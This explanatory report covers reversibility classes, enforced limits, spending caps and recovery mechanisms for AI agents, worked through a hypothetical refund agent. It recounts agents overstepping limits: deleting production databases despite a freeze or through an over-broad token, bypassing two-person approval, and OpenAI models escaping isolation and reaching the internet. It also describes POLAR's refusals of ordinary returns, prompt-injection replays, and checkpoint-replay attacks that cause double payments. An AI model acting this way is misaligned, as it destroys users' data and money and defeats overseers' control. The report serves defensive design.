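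MCP already lets a tool's maker attach four optional labels, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into Reversibility Classes for the 481 tools whose labels they could verify, and compared the results with their own draft classes. The two differed for 118 tools (24.5%). The label-based class was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33.

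Some of this disagreement was inevitable because the labels can't describe compensation. All 13 comparable R2 tools therefore received a different class, with 11 moving up to R4 and two down to R1. If the retailer required approval for R2 and above, using the labels instead of the draft classes would remove the approval requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41.

The labels can also be wrong or missing. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, warns that a server can label a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so software should distrust labels from unfamiliar servers. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no labels, and every server in the sample labelled either all of its tools or none. Under the standard, software should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool, but not all software does.

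Waghmare and Sufi's classes need checking too. Sufi reviewed 150 of the 536 tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. His rating matched the draft class for 75 tools (50.7%), was higher for 67 and was lower for six.

The mismatches don't show that the draft classes are right about half the time, because nobody knows the correct answers. A mismatch could mean that the draft, the review or neither was wrong. The review also wasn't independent, because Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong, because the AI overlooked an option that let a browser search tool write to a file. Other mismatches came from different views about whether to count notifications or about who had the authority to repair the damage.

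The way tools were sampled also lowered the match rate. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where disagreement was common, but only about a tenth of the tools in R0. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools would raise the match rate to about 74%, though it still wouldn't measure accuracy.

The draft and Sufi disagreed most about R1, where disagreement also matters most because the label would let an agent change things without asking. Of the 31 tools that the draft called restorable, Sufi kept only one in R1. He moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. By contrast, he agreed with the draft on 30 of the 34 tools it put in R4. In the paper's experiments with files, databases and browsers, some undo steps also failed or erased later work. A retailer therefore shouldn't accept an R1 label until it has tried the restoration itself.

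### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi next tested whether the classes help decide when an agent should ask for approval. They took 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and worked out where different rules would have paused the agent. The runs came from AgentDojo, a test of prompt-injection attacks, and τ²-bench, a test of customer service. Of these runs, 1,209 involved no attack.

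The simplest rule required approval for any call that wrote something. The session-aware rule required approval for any call in Reversibility Class R2 or higher, and a call's class could depend on what the agent had already done. Once the agent had read data, any call that could send data outside was classed as R4 unless the destination was on an approved list.

The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these to a particular action and excluded the other 18. The session-aware rule would have required approval for the action in all 29 cases, and the read/write rule in 18 of them. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the session-aware rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the read/write rule 1,895 times. A third rule that asked only about high-severity actions would have made 1,087 requests but required approval in only nine of the 29 attacks.

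The session-aware rule covered 11 more attacks than the read/write rule, with nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating web reading as a way for data to get out. Fetching a page can leak data because the web address goes to an outside server, and an attacker can get an agent to put private data in it. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web reading as ordinary reading, both rules covered 18 attacks. A retailer whose agent can't use the web would have no reason to expect the extra protection.

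The replay also provided no evidence that the classes would save employees work. Of the 770 runs that had succeeded without an attack, 119 would have finished without a request for approval, compared with 118 under the read/write rule. In the 456 retail runs, which most resemble the refund agent's work, either rule would have triggered 776 requests, or about 1.7 per run. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 17,000 requests daily, far more than people could read carefully. Giving the agent a budget for R2 actions might reduce the number, but the replay didn't include one.

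Refusing risky calls avoids the requests but can stop the agent from doing its job. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for a way to undo each call and refuses the call if it can't find a good enough one. On simulated retail tasks, it mostly blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, which the researchers had marked as irreversible because they have effects outside the system. Customers often want exactly these actions. Average task scores fell for five of the six models tested, and the score for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

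Scores on airline tasks rose for four of the six models. But a version of the system that found no usable way to undo any airline action, and so refused almost every change, raised one model's score about as much as the full system did. The benefit may have come from stopping weak agents from acting rather than from correctly judging which actions could be undone. The scores measured completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

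### Treating a limited action as safe

L3M, a system built at Amazon for running agents, sorts tools into four tiers by whether their effects can be undone (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). "Jail" tools only read. The system can undo what "tame" tools do. It can also reverse what "feral" tools do to the agent's own work, but others may already have seen the effects. It can't undo what "wild" tools do. By default, the agent can use a tame tool without review.

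An irreversible action can also be tame if a person has limited its reach in advance. L3M sets these limits with capability tokens, which are permissions that specify, for example, which websites a tool may contact. Publishing code to an approved destination is tame even though other people may copy it immediately. The Reversibility Classes would put the same disclosure in R4 even if its destination were limited.

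The choice would make a large difference to the retailer's emails. Suppose a token let the agent write only to the address on a customer's record. Under L3M's rule, the email tool would then count as tame, and the agent could send thousands of confirmations without waiting for approval. The token would stop the agent from sending a customer's order history to a stranger, but it wouldn't protect a customer whose record still lists an email account she once shared with her former partner. Under the Reversibility Classes, an employee would check that email, along with every harmless confirmation. Eisenach and colleagues accept that an approved destination doesn't make every disclosure acceptable, and say that tiers show where to focus review, not whether an action is harmless.

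L3M also relies less on people to label each tool correctly. It determines a tool's tier from the basic effects its code can have, such as writing a file or contacting a website, and won't start if a tool's actions are labeled as easier to undo than those effects allow. People still have to decide how reversible each basic effect is. The method also requires tools to be built within L3M's framework, so it can't establish what happens inside an outside payment service.

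Agents solve fewer tasks when they can use only tame tools. On 37 computing tasks, an agent restricted to them solved 27.0% within three attempts, compared with 41.7% when it could also run arbitrary commands without review. In other runs, a second model reviewed those commands and discussed any objections with the agent. Only 2.4% of the reviewed calls ended in a disagreement that a person would have had to settle. This suggests that a reviewing model could reduce the number of requests that reach employees, but it can also make mistakes, and a task in a test environment is a poor guide to the harm an email could do.

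### Reversible actions can still do serious harm

Waghmare and Sufi don't intend their classes to replace judgements of severity, because an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses or compensates for it. If the agent refunds $80 by mistake and the retailer takes the money back a month later, the retailer's accounts are correct again, but a customer who has already spent the money may be unable to pay a bill. Even exact restoration can come too late. If the agent deletes the record of someone waiting for a wheelchair part, the retailer might restore every detail the next day, after the part has missed the last delivery before the weekend.

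The harm can also involve people the retailer doesn't know about. Trofimov and Novikov call it "phantom compensation" when someone withdraws an action but another person's reaction to it remains. In their example, a supplier acts on an offer before the sender retracts it. Similarly, a customer who hears that a refund is coming might buy a replacement lamp the same afternoon, and cancelling the refund wouldn't undo that purchase.

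A high class also doesn't mean that the harm is serious. An email confirming an $80 refund and an email revealing a customer's new address are both R4, but only the second could put her in danger. If the retailer used the class alone, its employees would have to approve both, and the dangerous email would be one among thousands of trivial ones. If the retailer also recorded severity, ordinary software could send the confirmations from a fixed template with no address, and employees would need to check only the emails that the agent writes itself.

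## Setting limits the agent cannot exceed

Once the retailer has sorted its agent's actions, it can decide which ones the agent may take, on whose data and how often. It should then enforce these decisions as limits. As Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an agent's reach depends on its effective capabilities, and a warning in the prompt does not remove any of them.

In July 2025, a company founder who was using a coding agent from the software company Replit had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. Wang and colleagues recount that the agent ran destructive commands against the live system anyway and deleted the founder's production database. A message it produced afterwards called the deletion "without permission during an active code and action freeze".

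The freeze existed only as a written instruction, which the model could fail to follow. If the founder or Replit had withdrawn the agent's permission to write to the database during the freeze, the database would have rejected the deletion whatever the model produced. Giving the agent a copy of the database to work on would also have protected the original. Neither measure requires anyone to know why the model ignored the instruction.

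### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential is a password or token that a program sends to a service to show what the program is allowed to do. A broad token might work for every action on an account until someone cancels it. A narrow token works only for particular actions, on particular data, or in one environment, such as a test system. A short-lived token expires automatically.

When a customer opens a case, the retailer's software could create a token that allows the agent to read and refund only that customer's orders and expires after 15 minutes. The software would attach the token to each call the model requests, so the model would never see it and couldn't copy it into an email. If the agent requested another customer's orders, the order service would reject the request. Anyone who stole the token could use it only on that customer's orders, for at most 15 minutes.

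PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database when a coding agent used a token that gave it far too much access. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the accident happened on 24 April 2026, during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

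The agent found that some credentials didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data and didn't ask for confirmation. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single request deleted the production database and all the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

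PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup. Its customers lost reservations and other records they needed that weekend, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere.

Crane blamed both the agent and Railway. He also published what he called the agent's written confession, which listed the safety rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. An explanation a model writes afterwards is new text and may not describe what caused the deletion.

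Even without the confession, it is clear that the token's permissions should have been limited. PocketOS hadn't realised how broad they were. A token restricted to domains, or to the staging environment, would have prevented the deletion. The backups also needed to be stored somewhere the token couldn't be used to access.

An agent that uses a person's credentials can do everything that person can do. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, but the engineer's access let the agent bypass this requirement. Wang and colleagues report that the agent took an Amazon Web Services product in mainland China offline for about 13 hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

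Wang and colleagues classify the outage as a case of an agent having authority beyond its original purpose. Amazon blamed human employees for the agent's mistake, according to a February 2026 Verge article cited in *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026). The two explanations are compatible, because a person can give an agent too much access and the agent can then misuse it.

Both explanations also point to the same missing limits. Kiro needed its own identity, with fewer permissions than the engineer had, and the system that changes live services needed to block any change that two different people hadn't approved. If an account can skip the two-person rule, an agent using that account can too.

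### Workspaces, networks and untrusted text

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends nesting limits. The innermost limit confines the agent's program, and further limits cover its files, network connections, rate of requests and spending. Nested limits can contain the damage from a series of actions that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

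A sandbox is an isolated workspace where an agent can work on copies of files. If the agent deletes everything there, the originals survive. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that a cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. In a sandbox, this would have destroyed only the agent's workspace. Huang and Zhou point out that Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, can offer a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage the agent can do.

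A sandbox limits the refund agent less, because refunds and emails take effect in services outside the sandbox. But the retailer could give each session a fresh workspace and erase it when the case closes, so that files from one customer's case can't appear in another's.

A network restriction lists the addresses that the agent's workspace can contact and blocks all others. The refund agent needs only the retailer's database, the payment service and the email service. If a customer's message led the model to try to send data to an outside website, the connection would fail. The agent could still put the same data in an email, because the restriction has to allow the email service.

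The retailer can also separate untrusted text from the authority to act. A model with no tools would read the customer's message and could only fill in a form with an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary software would check that the order belonged to the customer and that the amount didn't exceed the price, then request the refund without using the message.

A customer could still falsely claim that a lamp was broken. But they couldn't persuade the agent to email them someone else's order history, because the form has no field for that request and the model reading the message can't send anything. The separation works only if the form is strict. If it had a field for "other instructions" and passed the contents to a model with tools, an attacker could use that field to instruct the model.

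Restricting which tools an agent can use together is a simpler way to achieve some of this. A developer in Lee and colleagues' study described an agent that could use a confidential sales database or Google Search, but never both together, because the company hadn't approved Google Search to receive the data.

### Caps for the refund agent

Caps limit how much an agent can do even when every individual action is permitted. Wang and colleagues cite a trading agent that an attacker manipulated into transferring cryptocurrency worth about $106,200. A cap on each transfer would have forced the attacker to take the money in smaller amounts, and a daily cap would have limited the total. Wang and colleagues also describe a vending business that went broke because its agent gave in to so many requests for free items and zero prices over three weeks. A cap on total losses could have stopped the giveaways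 before the money ran out.

To work out its own caps, the retailer can calculate the most the agent could lose in an hour. Suppose its systems can run 1,000 sessions in a busy hour and end each one after 12 consequential calls, which allows 12,000 calls. No order costs more than $500. At first, the agent has a broad credential that lets it refund any order in full or add up to $5,000 in store credit by editing a customer's record.

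If a fault turned every call into a $500 refund, the retailer would lose $6 million in an hour. If every call instead added $5,000 in store credit, the retailer could lose $60 million once customers spent it. Each call can do only one of these things, so the worst reachable loss is $60 million, not the combined $66 million.

The retailer might then set these limits:

| Power | Limit | Worst hour before | Worst hour after |
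|---|---|---|---|
| Issue refunds | $100 per refund, $200 per customer per day, and $20,000 in total in any 60 minutes | $6 million | $20,000 |
| Edit customer records | Only the current customer's name and phone number | $60 million in store credit | 1,000 records with wrong names or phone numbers |
| Delete customer records | No permission | Every record | None |
| Read orders | Only the current customer's orders, with a token that expires after 15 minutes | Every customer's orders | The orders of 1,000 customers |
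| Send emails | Two per session, to the address on the customer's record, using fixed templates with no delivery address | 12,000 emails with any text, to anyone | 2,000 mistaken confirmations |

The $100 ceiling alone wouldn't reduce the largest possible loss in an hour, because the agent could still give away $60 million in store credit. Blocking edits to store credit lowers that loss to $6 million, and the ceiling then lowers it to $1.2 million. With the $200 limit per customer, the agent can lose at most $200,000 across 1,000 sessions. The cap on total refunds lowers this to $20,000.

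The total cap has to be higher than normal refunds. If 400 of the 1,000 sessions in a busy hour end in a refund and the average refund is $40, the retailer pays out $16,000, so an hourly cap of $20,000 leaves some room. The retailer also needs a daily cap, because a fault that reached the hourly cap every hour could cost $480,000 in a day. With 10,000 sessions a day and the same share of refunds, normal refunds would total $160,000, so the daily cap might be $200,000.

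Small details in the software can weaken these caps. If the hourly cap reset on the clock hour, a fault could pay out $20,000 at 10:59 and another $20,000 at 11:00. Counting refunds over the previous 60 minutes prevents this. The software must also reserve each refund's amount under the cap before paying it. If it updated the total only afterwards, hundreds of simultaneous refunds could pass the check before the total changed.

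The $20,000 figure also holds only if the retailer has found every way the agent can give away value. For example, customers often want to change a delivery address. If the agent could do this, a fault could send one $500 order to the wrong address in every session. The worst hour would then cost $520,000 without the agent exceeding any refund limit.

### What developers do in practice

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who had worked on reducing the risks of an AI agent. Each developer chose one risk and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences, and the controls the team had used against them.

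Fifteen developers made their agents less adaptable, for example by giving them predetermined actions or responses. One turned an agent into a "predefined workflow". Fourteen checked whether the agent had completed its actions correctly, and 11 filtered its inputs or outputs. Nine controlled which data and tools an agent could access, eight restricted its tools or environment in other ways, and seven required users to confirm, approve or revise its actions. Only three mentioned stopping an agent that ran for too long.

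Many of these controls aren't enforced limits. The developers typically wrote rules into the agent's prompt, and one admitted that such rules can be violated, so "the constraints are not really constraints". Others used a second model to check the agent's work. Seventeen of the 35 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because a model ran them. A reviewing model might catch one misleading email and miss a similar one, whereas software that compares a refund with $100 gives the same answer each time.

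The developers had reasons for not building stronger controls. Twenty-two said reducing risk added engineering costs, and 13 said agents were too new for mature controls to exist. Ten struggled to assess the risks, which makes it hard to know whether a control is needed or working.

The numbers reflect what these developers mentioned and don't measure how common each control is across the industry. All the developers worked for one company, and the researchers recruited them for their experience in addressing agent risks. Teams that have never worked on these risks may have fewer controls.

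### The cost of tight limits

Twelve of the 35 developers said that reducing risk could make their agents perform worse. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent is. In experiments with L3M, Amazon's system for running agents, agents also solved fewer tasks when they could use only tame tools.

The retailer's employees also have to spend time on refunds above the ceiling. If 200 refunds a day exceed $100 and each takes an employee five minutes, that adds up to about 17 hours of work a day. Raising the ceiling to $200 would remove some of this work, but a single mistaken refund could be twice as large. The most the retailer could lose in an hour would stay the same, because the $20,000 cap would still apply. A retailer with a reliable cap on the total can therefore set a higher ceiling on individual refunds.

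Once a fault or an attacker has used up the $20,000 total cap, customers with genuine claims must wait or deal with an employee. Without the limit per customer, a fault could reach the cap in one minute by issuing 200 refunds of $100. The limit allows only two such refunds per session, so reaching the cap would take six minutes.

Limits can also cause errors by hiding information. If the agent's token covers orders but not deliveries, the agent may refund a lamp that the warehouse has already replaced. Huang and Zhou warn that overly aggressive filtering of what goes into a model's limited working memory can deprive an agent of critical information, and a narrow permission can have the same effect. Filters that hide personal data can also keep users from completing a task. A developer of a banking agent told Lee and colleagues that users may need to see sensitive details, such as a transaction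 ID.

The retailer could reduce these errors by letting the agent read more about the current customer, including deliveries and past refunds, without letting it change anything more. This is reasonable as long as the agent can't write its own emails. If it could, it might disclose any of the extra details it read.

Huang and Zhou describe the goal as the tightest containment that still allows the agent to do its task. To find it, the retailer can start with few permissions and have employees review the calls that the software refuses. If many refused calls come from honest customers with ordinary requests, the retailer can add a permission for that kind of request and recalculate the worst hour. This is safer than starting with broad access and learning from an accident which permissions the agent didn't need.

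### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

Capable models sometimes exceed the limits their developers set. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August.

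Despite these improvements, an agent working on a search task gained unauthorized, limited internet access on 20 September and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

Monitoring software detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the agent kept running for about two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown also failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers.

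OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers. Sandboxes restrict what the models can do, virtual machines separate each job from the underlying computer, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives a detailed account of the approach in Japanese.

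OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models in research. If the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job. A central system called Control Room can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier research jobs stop producing output.

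The retailer could copy this last feature. If the software that adds up refunds fails, the payment service should reject further refunds until that software is working again. Otherwise, a crash would remove the $20,000 cap when other things might also be going wrong.

OpenAI isolates its models less once employees start using them for ordinary work. A model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI tests the model's behaviour before allowing this, and then relies more on training, automated filters and monitoring than on isolation. The company faces the same trade-off as the IBM developers, because isolating a model makes it less useful to the people working with it. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) that the July incident showed isolation alone couldn't contain highly capable models.

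The September incident also shows why a deployer shouldn't rely on stopping an agent quickly. If the refund agent ran out of control for two and a half hours with only the $100 ceiling on refunds, it could pay out $3 million. With the $20,000 cap, it could pay out at most $60,000, by reaching the cap once at the start and again after each of the next two hours. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so stopping the agent after 35 seconds would have been too late.

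## Building the means to recover

The retailer's new limits keep the damage from a bad hour small enough to repair, but it has to set up the means of repair beforehand. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can add a way to undo an action afterward, because reversing the action depends on what it left intact.

### Keeping copies the agent can't damage

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment, such as a customer's record just before the agent edits it. If the agent enters a wrong phone number, ordinary software can restore the old one from the snapshot. A version history automatically keeps every earlier value, along with who changed it and when.

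For small mistakes, a version history is more useful than a full backup because it lets the retailer reverse only the agent's changes. Restoring a midnight copy of the whole database would correct the phone number but discard every order placed since then.

Snapshots may not save employees much work, though. Waghmare and Sufi searched their 2,158 recorded runs for actions that the agent could have taken without asking because a snapshot would have made them reversible. In their simulation, 15 of the 59 additions to files qualified, and the snapshots restored all 15 files exactly. But 14 of the 15 additions were in runs with a prompt-injection attack. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, snapshots would have removed one of the 1,904 requests for approval. The simulation covered only private files, so a retailer that also took snapshots of its customer records might see a larger benefit.

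Backups don't help if the agent can delete them, as happened at PocketOS. Jarmak recommends keeping the means of recovery outside the failure domain, which is everything that a single fault can damage. The retailer could store its backups in an account whose password the agent never has, with a service that blocks deleting or overwriting each copy for 30 days. The retailer should also check where it keeps that password. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while relying on credentials that, if stolen, could also be used to destroy the backups.

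Hourly backups can still lose an hour of changes, which at a busy time means those from 1,000 sessions. With a 30-day limit, the retailer also can't recover a record that the agent deleted five weeks ago and nobody missed until now.

### Delays, compensation and repeated requests

Restoring a copy can't bring back money or messages that have left the company, but the retailer can delay sending them. The agent's request joins a queue, and software carries it out 20 minutes later unless someone cancels it. A delay is the only mechanism in this section that lets the retailer take back an email, because the recipient hasn't seen a message that is still in the queue. The agent needs to receive a reply that the refund is pending, or it may request the refund again.

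Once an action has taken effect outside the company, the retailer may have to compensate for it. For each type of action, it decides in advance how to make up for a mistake, such as with a new charge for a wrong refund or a correction for a wrong email. It also keeps a list of what the agent did, so that employees can address the actions one by one, starting with the latest. The sequence can matter. If an agent cancelled an order and then refunded it, the retailer should recover the money before it reinstates the order, or it may ship a lamp the customer hasn't paid for.

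The timeout that causes a double refund needs a different safeguard. Before requesting a refund, the retailer's software creates an identifier and writes in a permanent log that it is about to refund $80 on order 4417. It then sends the request with the identifier, waits for the reply and records that the refund is complete. If the software crashes before the last step, the log shows a refund that started but may not have finished. When the software restarts, it sends the request again with the same identifier. If the payment service has already paid a refund with that identifier, it returns the original result without paying again.

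The log alone can't prevent a second payment. There is always a moment when the money has moved but the log doesn't show it yet, which Jarmak calls "the interval that cannot be closed". The payment service therefore has to recognise the repeated request. If it can't, someone must compare the log with the service's records before retrying the payment.

### An hour of mistaken refunds

Suppose that at 9:00 a faulty model update makes the refund agent treat questions about orders as refund requests and save order numbers in the phone number field. By 10:00, the agent has requested an $80 refund for each of 150 customers, and an email to confirm each refund. The total of $12,000 is below the hourly cap, so no limit stops the agent. At 10:00, an employee notices and stops both the agent and the queue.

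If the requests came at a steady rate, 50 of the refunds and their emails are still in the 20-minute queue. The other 100 refunds, worth $8,000, have gone out. The payment service replied too late to ten of these requests, so the retailer's software sent them again. The identifiers prevented a second $80 refund to the same customer, which the limit of $200 per customer would have allowed.

| Mechanism | What it achieves | What remains |
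|---|---|---|
| Version history | Restores 147 phone numbers | Three customers have already entered new numbers, which the retailer should leave alone |
| Separate backup | Nothing here, because the records still exist | The retailer would need it if the agent had deleted the records |
| 20-minute delay | Cancels 50 refunds, worth $4,000, and 50 emails | 100 refunds, worth $8,000, and 100 emails |
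| Request identifiers | Prevent ten second refunds, worth $800 | The ten original refunds |
| Compensation | Recovers $4,800 if 60 of the 100 customers pay the money back; sends 100 corrections | $3,200, and the trouble to customers who had relied on the money |

The delay is the easiest of these to improve. If the retailer held refunds for an hour, it could cancel all 150. Card refunds usually take days to reach a customer, so an extra hour would barely affect honest customers. A delay would be much harder to accept for an agent that answers urgent questions. It also only helps if someone checks the queue in time.

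The repair needs the same protections as the original work. If the program that sends 100 new charges crashes after the first 40 and starts again from the beginning, 40 customers could be charged the same $80 twice. The new charges therefore need identifiers too. After a larger failure, the retailer should also limit how quickly it sends repairs. Jarmak warns that repeated requests compete with live ones for the same service and add to its load just when it can handle less.

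### When undoing one change erases another

If the retailer restored the 150 old records, the three customers who had already corrected their phone numbers would lose those corrections. Waghmare and Sufi studied this problem with text files. They saved a copy of each file, then had an agent's tool edit the original. In some tests, they made a legitimate edit afterwards. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

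The first was to restore the whole file from the saved copy. This worked when nobody had edited the file since, but it erased the later work in all eight tests that included a later edit. The second restored the file only if it hadn't changed since the agent's edit. It never erased later work, but in those eight tests it also left the agent's mistake in place for someone to fix.

The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to identify the agent's changes. When the later edit was in a separate paragraph, the merge removed the agent's change and kept the later one in all four tests. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged in all four. In another set of tests, the saved copy was unavailable, so the system withheld the agent's edit.

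Restoring too much could be worse than the original mistake. Suppose the retailer's agent enters a wrong phone number for a customer, who then moves away from her former partner and updates her address. If the retailer restores her whole record to correct the phone number, her next parcel will go to her former partner's home. Restoring only the phone number avoids this.

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to undo changes in Git, a program that records successive versions of code, and in SQLite, a small database program. They ran 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. In Git, a saved version is called a commit, and the soft reset command undoes the latest one. This worked for ordinary commits. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress, so the next commit would not record the merge.

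The reset did more damage when another contributor had added a commit after the agent's. It removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file stayed on disk. When the test software first checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest, it undid nothing, and the contributor's commit stayed on the branch.

In one SQLite scenario, the agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. The obvious way to undo the agent's change was to drop (delete) the table, but that deleted the row too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a retailer that tested its repairs only by comparing the data before the mistake with the data after the repair would have counted this as a success. The retailer also needs to check that every legitimate change made since the mistake is still there.

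A conditional update was safer. The test software saved the old value before the agent's change, then restored it only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. This preserved later edits to other rows, and if someone had since changed the same row, the update did nothing. The retailer could repair its phone numbers this way. SQLite's rollback command didn't help because the tool had already committed the agent's changes, and rollback can cancel only changes that the database hasn't yet made permanent.

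In their last experiment, Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms in three browsers, closed the tab, and tried to get the drafts back.

| How the page kept the draft | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium 158 and Firefox 160 | Reopening the closed tab, Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Exact | Empty |
| Temporary storage for that tab | Empty | Exact | Empty |
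| Saved on the computer after every edit | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Saved on the computer after the first edit only | First edit only | Exact | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Restarting Chromium or Firefox recovered only what the page had saved on the computer, and restarting with a fresh browser profile recovered nothing. The researchers automated Safari in another way, which may explain some of the differences between browsers. Still, a rule that "closing a tab is reversible" would be wrong for some of these forms.

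The tests were small, and the researchers wrote the sample texts and chose scenarios likely to expose problems, so the results don't measure how often repairs fail in real use. They also made the edits one after another, so they didn't test two people changing a file at the same moment. A check that looks for later edits just before restoring the file could miss such a change.

### Restarting an agent can repeat a payment

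Many of the software frameworks that run agents save checkpoints of an agent's progress. If the agent crashes, the framework restarts it from the last checkpoint. This restores the agent's record of the conversation and its earlier steps, but it doesn't undo what the agent did in the outside world. If the agent paid someone after the checkpoint, the money is gone and the restored agent has no record of the payment.

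*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how someone could exploit checkpoint recovery to get paid twice. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank pays. The agent then contacts a receipt-confirmation service that Bob controls, and the service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

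The researchers tested this with a simulated bank and Anthropic's Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open model. The agent paid twice in all ten trials in which the software restored a checkpoint, and in none of the ten without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where it would do the most harm, so the result doesn't mean that every restart repeats a payment.

Banks and payment services already use reference numbers to catch repeated requests, but this works only if the repeated request has the same number. An ordinary program can save the number and send it again, but a language model writes the whole request again and may change any part of it, including the number. Zheng and colleagues note that this can happen even when developers set the model's randomness to zero, because of small rounding differences in the chips that run it.

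The refund agent could avoid the problem if ordinary software, rather than the model, built the identifier from the order number and the item. A restarted agent that asked to refund the same lamp would then get the same identifier, however it worded the request. This works because the retailer should refund a lamp only once. The approach would be harder to use for an agent that pays suppliers, because two $500 payments to Bob might be for different invoices, so the identifier would have to include the invoice number.

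Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back a used permission. In a second attack, a dishonest employee gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data, and the agent receives a token that is valid for one deletion. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to a checkpoint from just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. The attack worked in both trials when the server checked only that the token was genuine. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. A retailer whose managers approve refunds above $100 should keep such a list outside the agent, where restoring a checkpoint can't change it.

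These problems also occur outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. For example, CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) follows up by formally specifying how a framework should resume work, testing five frameworks against that specification, and providing a repair for the part that saves checkpoints.

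ACRFence is proposed software that would log every irreversible call. After a restart, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, the software would return the earlier result without repeating the action. If the recipient or the amount had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers haven't built this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call or be manipulated by an attack. For refunds, identifiers built from order numbers are simpler and don't depend on a model's judgement.

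### Letting an agent rewind its own work

Restoring an agent works better when its actions affect only files that the system can also restore. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and workspace files together as a checkpoint before each decision the model makes. If the agent concludes that it can't make progress, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed. The system restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the note and lets the agent try something else.

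The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments. Each had a hidden list of requirements, and after every attempt the agent learned only the first one it hadn't met. A run failed if the agent got stuck on the same requirement five times in a row. Without rewinding, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments and GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7%. Both did better with AgentRewind, which also outperformed both restarting with notes from earlier attempts and having a second model reject unsafe actions. For GPT-5.4, adding the second model produced markedly worse results than letting the agent continue unaided.

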